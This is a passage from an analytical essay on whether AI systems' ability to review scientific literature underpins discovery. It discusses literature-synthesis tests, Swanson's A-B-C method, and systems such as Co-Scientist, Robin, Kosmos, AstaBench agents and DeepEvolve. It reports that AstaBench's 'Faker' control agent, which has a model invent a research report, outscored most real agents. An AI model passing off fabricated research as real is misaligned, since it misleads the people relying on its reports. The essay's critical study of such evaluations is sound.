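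The instructions may also have limited how well the tools did. They required a source and page number for every claim, and penalised unsupported statements without rewarding interpretation, as Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge. None of the three syntheses was written by a person, so we can't tell whether a competent meteorologist following the same rules would have scored any higher.

The specific errors are more informative than the averages. One synthesis described an "absolute consensus" where there was none, although the instructions were to call something a consensus only if the articles demonstrated it. OpenAI had admitted to a similar weakness 18 months earlier. One quotation attributed to a published article came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. Another synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as do several of the 102 articles, but in the original 1968 definition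 the plume is the dry air above the moist layer.

No check of citations would catch that last error, because the cited articles contain it. It also matters most for discovery. Wolf and Zahavy worry about systems that absorb a field's accepted beliefs, and here a tool repeated a mistake that a careful reader of the same articles could have caught. Schultz and his co-authors caught it, and the misuse of the term was a central finding of their review.

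The tools did better at proposing future research than these errors suggest. NotebookLM only repeated gaps that the articles had already named, but Codex and Claude Code identified others themselves, including the need to trace the origin of the air across many events. Claude Code also found that some articles use the plume's name for the dry air and others for the moist air beneath it. Their suggestions came close to the recommendations in Schultz's review, although all three tools also suggested topics much broader than the plume.

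There are reasons to discount this a little. Four of the ten themes in the instructions pointed towards problems the review had raised. The models may also have trained on the review, which had been in print for more than a year. As with GIANTS, resemblance to what experts have already written isn't the best measure of a good question. Each tool did each task only once, on a single topic. The tests took place in July and August 2026, so newer models such as GPT-6 Astra might do better.

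### Automated systematic reviews

The plume review counted and classified articles. A systematic review like Cochrane's also has to extract figures, assess bias and estimate an effect, and people may base treatments on the result. The most relevant survey cited by Al Kalbani and colleagues is a 2025 one by Lieberum and colleagues, which covered 37 studies of language models in systematic reviews of health research. The researchers who ran those studies considered the models promising in about 20 of them (54%), and were neutral in nine and negative in eight. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the models were "not yet ready for use".

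Such a count is a better measure of the mood among researchers than of the models' accuracy. Most of the studies must have tested models that are now out of date, and they tended to examine individual steps of a review. Al Kalbani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared several tools on the same literature through every step.

Missed papers do much more harm to a systematic review than to other reviews. Cochrane's estimate of how much zinc shortens a cold used only eight trials. Codex's recall with a library login is roughly 80%. If a tool had that chance of finding each trial, and the chances were independent, it would find all eight about 17% of the time. With the 41% recall of the initial search, it would find about three on average. In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, because older articles and those from certain publishers tend to be missed together. This could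 bias the estimate as well as make it less precise.

Screening is easier to automate partially. Kong and colleagues describe ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions about which records to include and prioritises the rest accordingly. It reduces manual work while keeping recall high, but the reviewer still makes the decisions. This arrangement suits the tools in the plume test, which recognised the important articles but needed somebody to reject the others.

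AI systems also seem fairly reliable at extracting facts from papers when the questions are specific. In a study that Al Kalbani and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, to answer eight questions about each paper on a weather-forecasting program, and it was right 86% to 98% of the time. But errors accumulate over a whole review. If they are independent, all eight answers would be right for 85% of papers at 98% accuracy, and for only 30% at 86% accuracy. Cochrane has people extract the same figures independently for this reason. A developer could have several models do the same, although models that share training data may well make the same mistakes.

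The last steps of a review are harder to test. Even if a tool reproduced Cochrane's zinc review exactly, Hemilä and Chalker would object that it had combined lozenges with nasal zinc. If it grouped the trials as they prefer, it would be marked wrong on a test that used Cochrane's review as the answer key. Agreement with a published review is a good measure of how well a tool searches and extracts data, but not of its judgement where experts disagree.

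### Access, selection and judgement

Researchers usually separate finding the evidence from using it. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of succeeding at each step. In its pilot studies, even GPT-5 often failed when the answer was already in the text it had retrieved, because it missed the relevant passage, was misled by others or relied on what it had learned in training instead.

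For reviewing it helps to split the second part again, since leaving out a paper is a different mistake from misreading it. Kang and Xiong, in *ResearchArena*, similarly separate discovering papers, selecting them and organising what they contain. The chance that a relevant finding reaches the reader correctly is then

*P*(reached) × *P*(selected | reached) × *P*(judged correctly | selected)

If each of these is 90%, about 27% of the findings go missing or arrive wrong.

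The plume search without a login failed mostly because of a lack of access. Failures to select the right papers are easiest to see in the records of individual searches. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a new piece of research. In one example, an agent's first search returned two of the four target papers, but the agent left both out of its final ranking. Someone who checked only that ranking would have wrongly concluded that the search hadn't found them.

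Language models can misjudge which papers match a request. *ScholarQuest* (2026) describes a request for papers on image search that use deep learning. A language model accepted a paper that never says it uses deep learning, apparently because it mentions detecting objects in images. The guess may have been right, but the text didn't support it. In another case, human reviewers accepted a paper, but the model rejected it because it called the older approach a "classical version" instead of a traditional method.

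Reviewing literature also requires judgement about which studies belong together, how far to trust them and whether the field has repeated a mistake. Counting papers or checking quotations cannot detect errors in that judgement. It takes an expert to notice, for example, that the air in an experiment should have been dry.

These failures matter to different degrees for OpenAI's premise. Failures of access are almost no evidence about whether a system is ready for research, because a university can fix them by giving the system a password. Failures of selection are more serious, because a system that treats passing mentions as real research will misjudge what a field has already tried. Judgement is the part of reviewing most like doing research, but it is also the part with the least evidence, which comes mainly from two experts who often disagreed.

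### What a pass mark would have to include

The literature-review test needs a pass mark to show which systems are ready to do research, and no existing test has one. Kong and colleagues list four qualities that evaluations of automated reviews now measure: accurate citations, complete coverage, coherent writing and claims that the evidence supports. A review could have all four and still repeat the mistake about the plume if it cited the articles that contain the mistake.

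A test should give the system the same subscriptions as a researcher in the field. It should also require the system to name every paper it counts, so that no one has to take its total on trust, as with Gemini's 35 articles. The topic should come from a review that the model can't have seen in training. Repeating the test and using several topics would show whether a good result was luck.

A system's recall should be compared with that of human specialists. Two teams of specialists could search for the same literature separately, and the system should miss no more of the papers they found between them than a single team does. For a question with a numerical answer, an even better test would be to add the missed papers back and see whether the conclusion changes. Missing 20 articles that mention the Spanish plume in passing is much less serious than missing one of eight zinc trials.

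To pass the selection part of the test, a system should have to score much higher than the trivial strategy of including every paper. Codex would fail, since it scored 21% and that strategy scored 18%. The test should also contain questions that no paper answers, as LitQA2 and AutoResearchBench do, because a reviewer has to be able to report that no answer exists.

Judgement is the hardest part to specify. Experts should grade the system's reviews blind, mixed in with reviews that people wrote under the same instructions, a comparison the plume test lacked. Some topics should contain an error that the literature has repeated, and some should contain a real dispute, such as the one over zinc. On the disputed topics, the system should pass if it explains why the two sides reach different conclusions, whichever side it prefers. Graders could also count how many of the statements that the system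 presents as settled really are settled.

A system should have to pass each part separately. Averaging the scores would let Codex's perfect quotations make up for its poor judgment of what matters, which someone hiring a research assistant wouldn't accept.

Under Maxwell's distinction, a second, narrower standard may suit systems that need only the papers relevant to their own experiments. The initial plume searches did poorly even by that standard, since the best found 12 of the 18 substantial articles. A system about to announce a new proof needs to meet a stricter standard for recall.

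Passing a test of literature review would show only that a system reviews literature well. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, cautions that strong results on deep research tasks "should not be mistaken for autonomous scientific discovery". *AstaBench* (2025) includes both literature tasks and complete research projects, so systems can be compared on both.

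## What has come from connecting published findings

Decades before language models, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, tried to make medical discoveries by reading. He had trained as a physicist and was new to medicine. In 1986 he coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published findings but that nobody has drawn, because the findings are scattered across papers with different readers. Researchers now use the term "literature-based discovery" for joining such findings to infer a new hypothesis. If this works, reviewing literature can supply the idea for a discovery as well as prepare for one.

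### The A-B-C pattern

Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too strongly in the cold. His reasoning had four steps:

1. Some papers reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous.
2. Other papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome often have unusually viscous blood.
3. Researchers in the two areas hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson found no paper that proposed fish oil as a treatment.
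4. If viscous blood contributes to the attacks, fish oil might reduce them.

Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) describes the general pattern. If one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, then A may be linked to C. Here A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's syndrome.

The pattern yields a hypothesis, and only a trial could settle whether it is true. It may well be false even if both sets of papers are right, because viscous blood might be a result of Raynaud's syndrome instead of a cause, or fish oil might change viscosity too little to matter.

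In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a controlled trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with primary Raynaud's syndrome, which has no known underlying disease. It didn't help patients whose symptoms came from another disease. Swanson seems to have been at least partly right, but the trial was small. His chain from A to B to C also gave no reason to expect that fish oil would help only one of the two groups.

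Swanson later did the same for migraine. He noticed that a lack of magnesium causes symptoms similar to those of migraine, and that no paper had connected the two. According to Elicit, clinical trials later supported his suggestion that magnesium could help.

### Why few discoveries followed

Elicit concludes in its essay that real discoveries from connecting published findings "remain few and far between" and that working scientists have made little use of the methods, even though the company sells software for reviewing literature and so has a reason to be enthusiastic about the approach.

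One reason is that developers had no good way to tell whether their methods worked. For more than three decades, they mostly checked whether a new program could repeat Swanson's discoveries and a few others. This test is weak because a developer who knows that the answer is fish oil can adjust a program until it ranks fish oil first, and two programs that both find fish oil may differ greatly in their other results.

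A later kind of rediscovery test counts a prediction as correct if papers from after the cutoff date mention the two concepts together. It uses far more examples, but most are trivial, so a program could score well by predicting that papers on diabetes will mention blood sugar. In materials science, programs have recovered known discoveries in this way from the abstracts of earlier papers, but Elicit found a lack of new discoveries.

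The number of possible connections is also enormous. Elicit estimates that there are about 100 million papers, which makes about 5 quadrillion pairs. A program that checked a billion pairs an hour would need about 570 years. Programs can reduce the number by comparing concepts instead of papers, but somebody still has to pick out the few that matter. Swanson had to do this for fish oil, whereas the models in GIANTS were given two papers that already belonged together.

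The most successful recent example in Elicit's account is baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In January 2020 the company BenevolentAI searched for drugs that might treat COVID-19, using a network of biological facts drawn largely from papers. Baricitinib acts on a protein called AAK1, which helps viruses enter cells, so the argument had the same form as Swanson's. BenevolentAI narrowed 378 candidates to six within two days, then chose baricitinib. A trial found faster recovery and lower mortality, and the American drug regulator authorised it for emergency use that November.

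### Matching known drugs to diseases

Programs like BenevolentAI's follow links between terms, while a language model can also read the reasoning in a paper and consider a scientist's particular problem. Google's Co-Scientist is the best-known attempt to use this ability. When its *Nature* paper came out, Google DeepMind (2026) said that discovery relies on a researcher's ability to connect disparate facts and choose the right hypothesis to test, a view close to Swanson's.

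*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches for papers and writes hypotheses, another checks them against the literature, and a third runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses. A fourth agent improves the leading hypotheses, sometimes by combining them, and the cycle repeats.

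Co-Scientist gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rises when the hypothesis beats a rival. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system ran for longer. But the system also judges the contests, so the higher ratings may reflect how it judges rather than better ideas. Human experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 problems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the roughly 2.5 expected from random ranking.

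Laboratory tests are better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues restricted Co-Scientist to the 78,200 possible pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, they showed its top 30 candidates to oncologists, who picked five to test. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

In a second round, Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from its list, and one, KIRA6, worked. The reasoning was again A-B-C. KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, which researchers had already explored as a target in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6.

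KIRA6 looks promising mainly because it halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, but took 18 times that concentration, 180 nanomolar, to do the same in a control line of non-cancerous cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, much more than the control cells. In patients whose cancer resembled those lines, a dose high enough to work would presumably harm healthy cells first.

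Altogether, four of the eight drugs worked on cells, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well another method would have done. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist with other language models and with experts' best guesses, but not with established computational methods for repurposing drugs, such as the kind BenevolentAI used. A test of cancer drugs chosen at random would also have helped. Binimetinib already treats melanoma and pacritinib treats a bone marrow cancer, so it isn't very surprising that they harm leukaemia cells. (Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, would be an awkward choice for patients, because its manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 after it caused deaths.)

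Co-Scientist also suggested treatments for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Experts selected three of its hypotheses, each about a different type of drug that changes how genes are switched on and off. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types reduced fibrosis in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, was already approved to treat a cancer.

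In these tests, the links between drugs, proteins and diseases came from the literature. Oncologists and other specialists chose which candidates to test, and the experiments ruled out half of the individual drugs for leukaemia. A system that ranked its candidates badly could still look good, because the experts would discard its worst ideas.

### From one experiment to the next

Robin, a system from FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to form new hypotheses. Its first project was on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. *Nature* published the Robin paper, by Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper.

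According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), Robin's agents used the literature to propose strengthening phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear away waste. They then looked for drugs that might do this. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the data. One drug that increased phagocytosis was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

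Robin then proposed an experiment measuring which genes became more active in treated cells, to find out why ripasudil worked. One of these genes was ABCA1, a possible new target for treatment, whose protein pumps fats out of cells. Papers might have led someone to suspect ABCA1, but showing that ripasudil affects it in these cells required new data.

Robin also suggested KL001, an experimental compound that alters cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse (2025) reports that nobody has given KL001 to people and that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. KL001 is therefore a more original suggestion than ripasudil, but it is much further from use because doctors have no experience of its safety.

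People did Robin's experiments, and Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that human analysts also confirmed its analyses. Neither drug has been through a trial for macular degeneration, and Nature Asia (2026) notes that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers say that their discovery is not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously surprising move by AlphaGo. One of them, Andrew White, welcomed comments that ripasudil was obvious in retrospect, because they meant people found the idea believable. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis is also fairly obvious once somebody has put the two sets of papers side by side.

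Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that most of both systems' published examples are hypotheses of one simple kind, that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Such hypotheses suit literature synthesis unusually well because the drugs already exist, papers describe what they do, and a laboratory can test them on cells fairly quickly. Success with these hypotheses is weaker evidence of how the systems would do on questions where nobody has a list of possible answers.

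### How much earlier papers had given away

Co-Scientist's most famous result answers a harder question, which is how the same stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, reached several species of bacteria. cf-PICIs can spread between bacteria and carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel in a protein shell that they make themselves, but to enter a new cell the shell needs a tail, which they take from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail works only on certain bacteria, which made the spread across species hard to explain.

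José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues found through experiments that the tailless shells can join with tails from different kinds of phage, and that each kind of tail lets the shells enter different bacteria. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, they report that its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the system produced its hypotheses in two days, while the team had spent most of a decade on the problem.

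Co-Scientist couldn't have looked up the answer, because it was unpublished. But Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the scientists gave the system their research question, introduction and list of references. One of the earlier papers, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which Penadés co-authored, had already established that cf-PICIs depend on phage tails to infect cells.

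Once that was known, much less of the problem remained. The 2023 paper linked cf-PICIs to phage tails, and it is a basic fact that a phage's tail is linked to the species it infects. Together, these findings give the hypothesis that cf-PICIs reach new species by using different tails. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already in print separately and that the system put them together. Comparing two days with a decade is therefore misleading, because the system received some of that decade's findings.

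Still, the 2023 paper's researchers hadn't made this connection straight away. They at first thought that the elements took tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that the shells could pick up loose tails outside it. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it missed this apparent restriction. If so, a more careful review might have led it away from the right answer, much as more facts about yeast might have hindered Adam. We can't tell from one case whether the system had a good reason to ignore the restriction or was lucky.

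People disagree about whether to call this original. In the online discussion *sparks of original thought*, one side argued that the system had only combined information it was given. The other side quoted Penadés, who said that the system's other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. If that hypothesis turns out to be true, it would be better evidence of originality than the famous one, since nobody could have given the system the answer. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised that AI can create new knowledge by combining existing knowledge, but she considered the study more of a showcase.

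The dispute is partly about what "original" means. If an idea is original only when no part of it has been published, then Swanson's discoveries weren't original either. For someone who wants to know how bacteria spread resistance, it matters little whether the parts of the answer were already published, as long as nobody had combined them and the answer is right.

### The same idea under different names

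Researchers sometimes miss connections between two fields because the fields use different words for similar things. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, in which GPT-5 linked work on density estimation and convex geometry to multi-objective optimisation.

Density estimation means working out from a sample how likely different values are, for instance estimating the distribution of heights in a country from 1,000 measurements. Multi-objective optimisation means choosing between options when goals conflict, such as making a car both cheap and safe. A keyword search for one would probably not return papers on the other. Bubeck and colleagues say GPT-5 can find connections between fields that use different vocabularies because it searches by underlying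 concepts.

They put this example in their chapter on literature search, along with GPT-5's searches for published solutions to Erdős problems, and keep new scientific results in a separate chapter. That seems right, because learning that another field has studied a similar problem can save a mathematician months of work, but the mathematician still has to decide what to do with that information.

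Connections in mathematics have a big advantage over those in biology because someone can check them on paper. In another example, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper about gradient descent, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function by moving downhill in steps. The paper proved that the improvement from each step never exceeds the one before if the steps are no larger than 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the function's slope can change. After about 18 minutes, GPT-5 Pro had a proof that this also holds for larger steps, up to 1.5/*L*.

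Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct. It wasn't a new record, because the human researchers had already reached the best possible limit, 1.75/*L*, in a later version of the paper. But it shows how far a system can get by starting from a published paper when no experiment is needed. A similar improvement to a hypothesis about leukaemia would have required more work with cells.

### Reading papers and data together

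Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset as well as a question. It runs many agents at once, some searching the literature and others analysing the data (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). The agents add their findings to a shared record, which the system uses to choose their next tasks. On average, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code in a run, which lasts up to 12 hours.

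Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked experts to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. Overall, 79.4% were accurate, but the figure depended heavily on the type of statement. The numbers of statements below are the only ones that fit the percentages they published:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
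| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Mitchener and colleagues use "synthesis" for interpretations that combine the data with the literature. The last row is therefore closer to a measure of how well the system turns findings into a conclusion, not of how well it synthesizes literature. The row covers only 19 statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%, but it was probably lower than for the other two types. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each type, and errors are independent, all three will be right only about 41% of the time.

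Kosmos could usually report correctly what a paper found or what a dataset contained, but it was much less reliable when interpreting the two together. This gives some support to the view that reviewing and discovering are different skills. However, judging an interpretation is harder than checking a calculation, and some of what the experts marked as errors may be matters of reasonable disagreement.

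Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three repeat findings from unpublished or preprinted work that Kosmos didn't open while it ran. The researchers describe the other four as new contributions, but two of these add evidence for existing discoveries. In one, Kosmos found statistical evidence that high levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. The third is a new method of analysis. The researchers classify the fourth, a finding about how neurons age, as a new discovery that no human researcher had made.

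For one of the three repeated findings, the experiment and measurements came from Kamal and colleagues. They had activated certain neurons in mice, which cooled the animals' bodies and protected their brains from injury. To find out whether the cold was responsible, they kept a second group warm while activating the same neurons, and those mice had no protection. They then measured chemicals in the brains of both groups and a control group, 17 mice in all.

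Kosmos was given these measurements and asked to explain the protection. It found that some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA had become scarcer while the finished products had become more common, which suggested that the cells were recycling old material to save energy. Its literature agents found papers reporting that cells do this when cold or short of oxygen. Kamal and colleagues had reached the same conclusion, and the two analyses shared nine of the 15 chemicals that changed most.

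Kosmos also tried to rule out that the cells were making building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues caution that it couldn't do so with these data, which show how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it. Neither more reading nor more analysis would have fixed that, because somebody would have to measure the process over time.

People contributed more to this result than the phrase "AI scientist" suggests. They thought of keeping one group of mice warm, performed the experiment and decided that the chemicals were worth measuring. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues separately estimated 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. More than half of that time is for reading papers, whether or not they turned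 out to be useful.

### Where experiment has to begin

When Penadés put his question to Co-Scientist, it gave him five plausible hypotheses and ranked the right one first. He knew it was right only because his team had already done the experiments. If he had asked before doing them, he would still have had to find out whether shells could join with tails from different phages and infect different bacteria. A better summary of the literature would not have helped, because nobody had yet made the measurement that could decide the matter.

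Researchers can make more progress on other questions without a new experiment. A mathematical proof doesn't need one, and neither does a new analysis of existing data if the data include the right measurements. But as the zinc dispute shows, people can disagree about whether the data are enough.

For binimetinib, the literature was more informative than the experiment. Co-Scientist's suggestion of the drug passed the test on leukaemia cells, but an earlier trial had tried it on its own in patients with this leukaemia who had certain mutations and had already received many treatments. The drug showed limited benefit. A trial in patients, even a disappointing one, is usually better evidence about a treatment than a test on cells.

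Co-Scientist suggested getting round this by giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients. But in a later analysis, it identified good candidates for the drug as frail patients who had already had many treatments, because binimetinib avoids dangerous interactions with their other medicines. Gottweis and colleagues present this as a success, but it's an odd recommendation because these patients resemble the ones who had benefited little. Avoiding an interaction doesn't help if the drug doesn't work, and someone comparing the evidence carefully should have addressed this before proposing another trial.

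Reading can also fail because researchers often don't publish experiments that didn't work. Several laboratories may have already tried and abandoned an A-B-C connection that looks new. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, has little access to negative results and may repeat incorrect findings. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both want access to negative and unpublished results.

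These gaps matter more as hypotheses become easier to produce. At a Google event in 2025, Annalisa Pawlosky, one of Co-Scientist's developers, explained how researchers study the nerve disease ALS. As R&D World reports, turning patients' cells into motor neurons takes about three months, and ageing the neurons takes another eight to 12 weeks. Co-Scientist can produce thousands of ideas in that time. If a laboratory could test 20 ideas every five months, it would need more than 20 years to test 1,000.

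Literature synthesis is most valuable just before an experiment, when it can eliminate ideas that published evidence already counts against. Swanson could suggest fish oil because both halves of the argument had already been published. The argument was a reason to run a trial, but only a trial could show which patients fish oil would help.

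## Whether better use of the literature brings better research

Swanson's success with fish oil doesn't show whether systems that use the literature better generally do better research. To find out, researchers can either compare many systems to see whether those that review the literature better also do better research, or change one system's access to the literature and see how its research changes.

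### The cell that should be empty

Every system belongs in one of four cells:

| | Makes discoveries | Makes no discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews literature well | possible | possible |
| Reviews literature badly | impossible if reviewing is necessary | possible |

If discovery strictly requires literature synthesis, the bottom left cell must be empty. The other three can contain any number of systems. For example, Elicit's reviewing tool scored 85.5% on the long questions about computer science papers in *AstaBench*, but it can't carry out a research project. This example is compatible with OpenAI's premise, which is only that reviewing is necessary.

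Discoveries are rare, so failing to find a system that reviews literature badly but makes discoveries would be weak evidence that the ability to review must come first. If 20 systems reviewed badly and each had a 5% chance of making a discovery anyway, there would still be a 36% chance that none of them made one.

A system that makes discoveries but reviews literature badly would show that reviewing ability isn't strictly necessary. AlphaEvolve may not be such a system, because although it doesn't read papers, the language model inside it might review them quite well if asked. The yeast robot Adam is a better candidate because it couldn't read papers at all, although it relied on databases that people had compiled partly from papers.

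A correlation between how well AI systems review literature and how well they do research may only reflect general ability. Comparing systems that use the same model is one way to control for this.

### Eighteen agents that attempted both

The Allen Institute for AI built *AstaBench* from 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems. The literature tasks include finding papers, answering questions about them and comparing them in tables. The end-to-end research tasks require an agent to plan a study in AI, write the code, run the experiments and report the results.

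Of the 57 agents tested, 18 attempted everything. Most of them combined a general language model with one of two simple frameworks: ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Smolagents Coder, in which it acts by writing code. These are their scores in percent:

| Model | ReAct, literature | ReAct, research | Smolagents, literature | Smolagents, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
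| GPT-5 | 54.6 | 36.1 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| o3 | 46.8 | 28.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 43.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.5 | 12.6 | 38.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36.2 | 4.6 | 20.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 0.5 | 35.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 1.5 | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.8 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 0.5 |

The remaining agent, Asta v0, came first in both categories, with 62.2% for literature and 68.8% for research.

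The literature and research rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.82 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Literature scores predict the research ranking better than coding scores do (0.65), even though the research tasks involve a lot of coding. This is the best evidence so far for the literature-review test.

The relationship disappears when each model is compared with itself across the two frameworks. Eight models ran in both. For four of them, the framework with the higher literature score also had the higher research score, and for the other four it had the lower research score. GPT-5, for example, scored higher on literature with ReAct but higher on research with Smolagents. Eight pairs are too few to rule out a real connection, and some of the differences are tiny. But it seems likely that most of the overall correlation comes from some models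 being more capable in general.

Asta v0's success at both paper search and research also can't show that either ability supports the other, because Asta v0 combines several specialised agents and evidently used one for searching and another for research. It spent exactly as much per paper search as the institute's search agent, and exactly as much per research project as the institute's research agent.

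The research scores call for some caution, because 12 of the 18 agents scored lower than one that did no research. The designers included this agent, called Faker, as a check. It prompts a language model to make up a research report, and it averaged 32.3% over the two sets of research tasks. The correlation therefore depends a lot on the order of the 12 agents that scored below Faker. Among the six that beat Faker, the correlation falls to 0.54, which could easily be due to chance.

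Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether discovery depends on reviewing, because the research tasks require little reviewing. They include tools for running code but none for searching papers.

### The hard set a year later

The agents in the table date from 2025, and scores on the harder of the two sets of research tasks have risen since then. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* that their system, developed at Zhejiang University, scored 81.6% in September 2026 using a DeepSeek model. The next best entry on the leaderboard, a version of ReAct with Claude Opus 4.7, scored 65.5%.

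Each task tells the agent which hypothesis to test, which conditions to compare and what to measure. The score is the share of required items that the agent completed, such as building a baseline or calculating a metric. Qiushi completed every item in four of the 40 tasks (10%), which is about what one would expect. The tasks have 12.7 required items on average, and a system with an 82% chance of completing each item, independently of the others, would complete all of them about 8% of the time.

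Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure whether the findings are new or interesting. A system could score 100% without discovering anything, so we can't use Qiushi's result to place the system in a column of the two-by-two table. We can't place it in a row either, because their report covers only the hard set.

In one task, knowing the literature may have lost Qiushi a point. The instructions described FactCC, a tool for checking the accuracy of summaries, as extracting facts from text. Qiushi noticed that the real FactCC instead classifies sentences as consistent or inconsistent with a document, and built its version that way. The grader marked this component as missing, probably because it didn't match the instructions.

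### Adding a literature search to AlphaEvolve's method

Changing one system's access to the literature should be more informative than comparing different systems, provided nothing else changes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, added a literature search to a loop like AlphaEvolve's. They called the new system DeepEvolve. Each round has five steps:

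1. A planner looks at the current program and at earlier attempts, and writes five to ten search queries.
2. A second model searches the web, including collections of scientific papers, and summarises what it finds.
3. A third model compares possible methods and writes a proposal with an outline of the code.
4. A coding agent carries out the proposal, and a debugging agent tries to fix any errors.
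5. An evaluator scores the program and stores it for later rounds.

One test was to predict the side effects of drugs from their molecular structure. Without the research steps, 100 rounds of evolution raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The best program was a direct modification of the original, and further modifications didn't improve on it. With research, the score reached 0.815.

Liu and colleagues report an ablation of the research steps for this task and one other, in which the program has to pack circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible:

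| Task | Starting score | Best without research | Best with research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular prediction | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Circle packing | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

Research quadrupled the improvement in molecular prediction, from 0.006 to 0.024. In circle packing, evolution alone achieved about 90% of the improvement.

It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from reading. DeepEvolve can also edit several files at once and debug its own code, neither of which was in AlphaEvolve's published design. In circle packing, debugging raised the share of programs that ran successfully from 54% to 100%. On the molecular task, DeepEvolve without research scored the same as the AlphaEvolve-style system, so the ablation may have removed multi-file editing and debugging as well as the literature search.

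Even if both versions could debug, the research steps also make the system plan, compare several options and write a proposal before it changes the code, which might help even without any papers. 100 rounds with research also use more computation than 100 rounds without it. The ablation table gives one score for each condition and doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

Reading could plausibly have helped DeepEvolve by supplying existing methods. The improved molecular program hid recurring chemical groups from the model and trained it to reconstruct them. It also used contrastive learning, which trains a model to recognise different versions of the same thing. DeepEvolve adopted existing methods for Parkinson's disease and patents too. But the language models may well have learned these methods during training. To test whether reading helped, someone could keep all the research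 steps but have a model answer the search queries from memory.

### Small gains near the frontier

The gains across all nine tasks varied enormously:

| Task | Improvement over the starting program |
|---|---|
| Circle packing | 666% |
| Reading chemical structures from images | 35.9% |
| Polymer properties | 13.9% |
| Parkinson's disease progression | 11.8% |
| Finding cell nuclei in images | 6.9% |
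| Molecular prediction | 3.0% |
| Matching phrases in patents | 1.4% |
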